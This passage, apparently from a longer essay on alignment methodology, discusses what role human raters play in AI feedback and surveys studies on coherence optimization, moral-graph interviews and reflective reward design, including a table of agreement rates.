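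Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study methods in which a model revises its own answers. Their algorithm resamples the model's answer to one question at a time, given its answers to all the others, until the whole set is coherent. They show that this can improve accuracy if the model's original expectations are close to the process that produced the right answers. If a mistake is common in the text the model learned from, making its answers coherent could preserve the mistake.

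### The rater's role

Whether a developer may overrule a rater depends on why the developer asked for the rater's judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might have, and rejecting a rule means something different in each.

In the first, which he calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this model, the designers decide whether to accept the rule. They can keep the labels if they like longer answers and discard them if they don't, whatever the invented rater thinks of the rule. The rater's objection may still reveal that the instructions were misleading.

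Raters can also provide evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether an answer is accurate, a rater who says "I was skimming and took length as a sign of effort" gives the developer reason to trust those 7 picks less. If the evidence concerns what the community likes, the picks and the rater's rejection of the inferred rule are both data about one member, and the developer needs a representative sample of members. The rejection does not bind the developer in either case, but ignoring it would be irrational.

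The third role is authority. A group of raters, unlike a single rater, can act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to follow them even if it thinks they are mistaken. The group has to be random or representative, and the developer has to agree to be bound.

If a group of annotators rejected the rule "prefer longer answers" after producing labels that favour length, its two decisions would conflict. The rejection seems the better guide for training, because the members knew they were deciding on a rule for everyone, whereas they made the labels by comparing two answers at a time.

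Coyne argues that raters should have different roles on different questions. He would let companies decide matters of style, because it is their product and their reputation. He would treat raters' judgments as evidence on factual accuracy and on what the public finds offensive, and give raters authority over how a model handles political controversy. He therefore recommends splitting a vague quality such as helpfulness into parts and collecting separate feedback on each.

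The invented rater's two rules might then fall under different roles. Length is mostly a matter of style, so the company could overrule the rater. Completeness is partly factual, since an answer about a medicine that omits a dangerous interaction is incomplete regardless of taste. Coyne admits somebody must still decide how much each part counts. His argument from ownership is also weaker if a few companies' chatbots serve most of the public, because people who dislike a company's style have few alternatives.

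His more practical warning is against mixing the roles. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Raters who guess differently produce labels that mean different things. A question such as "do you endorse this rule?" would have the same fault. A company might also present a rule as the public's decision while quietly keeping a veto, which would let it shift the blame for harm it could have prevented. OpenAI's staff avoided that problem when they rejected some of the changes drawn from the public's rankings, because they treated the participants as evidence and said so openly.

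### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption, behind much of this debate, that preferences are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

Under this proposal, the developer would ask the invented rater whether a rule is fair for an assistant that everyone uses, rather than whether it is the rater's own preference. People already judge human roles this way. A good doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold, even if the patient wants them.

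People still have to work out which norms they accept by judging cases, stating principles or reflecting on both, and even reflection may not lead them to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled communities in which every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even then, it was surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. A company that asks its raters to reflect carefully should therefore expect to need a vote or a compromise at the end.

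### Interviews that produce a moral graph

Some researchers have built reflection into how they collect feedback. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about three divisive prompts, one of which asked for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asked what a person would pay attention to when giving good advice in that situation, then wrote up the answer as a short description of a value.

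Participants next read about someone who had moved from one value to another, then judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a moral graph, in which arrows run from each value to those that participants considered wiser for the same situation. A developer can then train a model towards the values judged wiser.

Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants hadn't voted their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled those people experts. The approval figures are high for such divisive topics, but they measure opinions of the process. People can feel well represented by an interview and still dislike how a model behaves after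 training on the result. The judgements about wisdom may also depend on how persuasive the software's stories are.

### A dialogue that guesses the rule

A smaller project comes closer to showing people a rule inferred from their own judgements. In Blair, Larson and Law (2024), *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched clips of a simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. They judged whether one of the agents was behaving respectfully and explained why.

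After the person judged a few clips, a language model guessed what those judgements depended on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other factors to consider, such as picking up litter. The person said whether the guess was right and could judge the clips again. The person then answered a question about a clip the system could not classify confidently, and the system used the whole conversation to judge new clips on the person's behalf. A second study used the same procedure with nine people and the Moral Machine's crash scenarios.

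*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), the final version of the work, compares this system with one without the reflective dialogue and with small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels.

| Agreement with the person's own labels | Respect (21 people) | Crashes (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
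| Network trained on 30 labels | 59% | 79% |

The dialogue helped most with the concept of respect, which meant quite different things to different people. One participant relied on a single feature, three used seven each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. For the crash scenarios, a network trained only on people's choices did much better than the dialogue. Its task was easier because it received each scenario as a list of 26 numbers. A network given pictures instead scored 67%.

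The comparison probably overstates how well the dialogue uncovered what people already thought. Seven of the 21 participants rejudged the farm clips, as did one of the nine in the second study, and several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Everyone labelled the test clips after the dialogue. If a suggestion changed someone's mind, their later labels would fit the full dialogue better than the explanations they gave before it. The comparison system had only those earlier explanations, according to the 2024 version. Part of the nine-point gain may therefore come from people moving towards the system's ideas.

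Someone who believes that people form preferences through reflection wouldn't count this against the method, but would want to know whether the new definition lasted and whether different suggestions would have led the same person to a different definition. Blair and colleagues didn't test either.

Reflection also takes time that people could spend making more choices. The dialogue about respect took 16 minutes on average, and labelling 50 clips took less than 14 minutes. At that rate, each person could have labelled about 59 clips during the dialogue, almost twice as many as the networks learned from. The researchers recommend the dialogue mainly where people disagree about what a value means and have few examples to judge.
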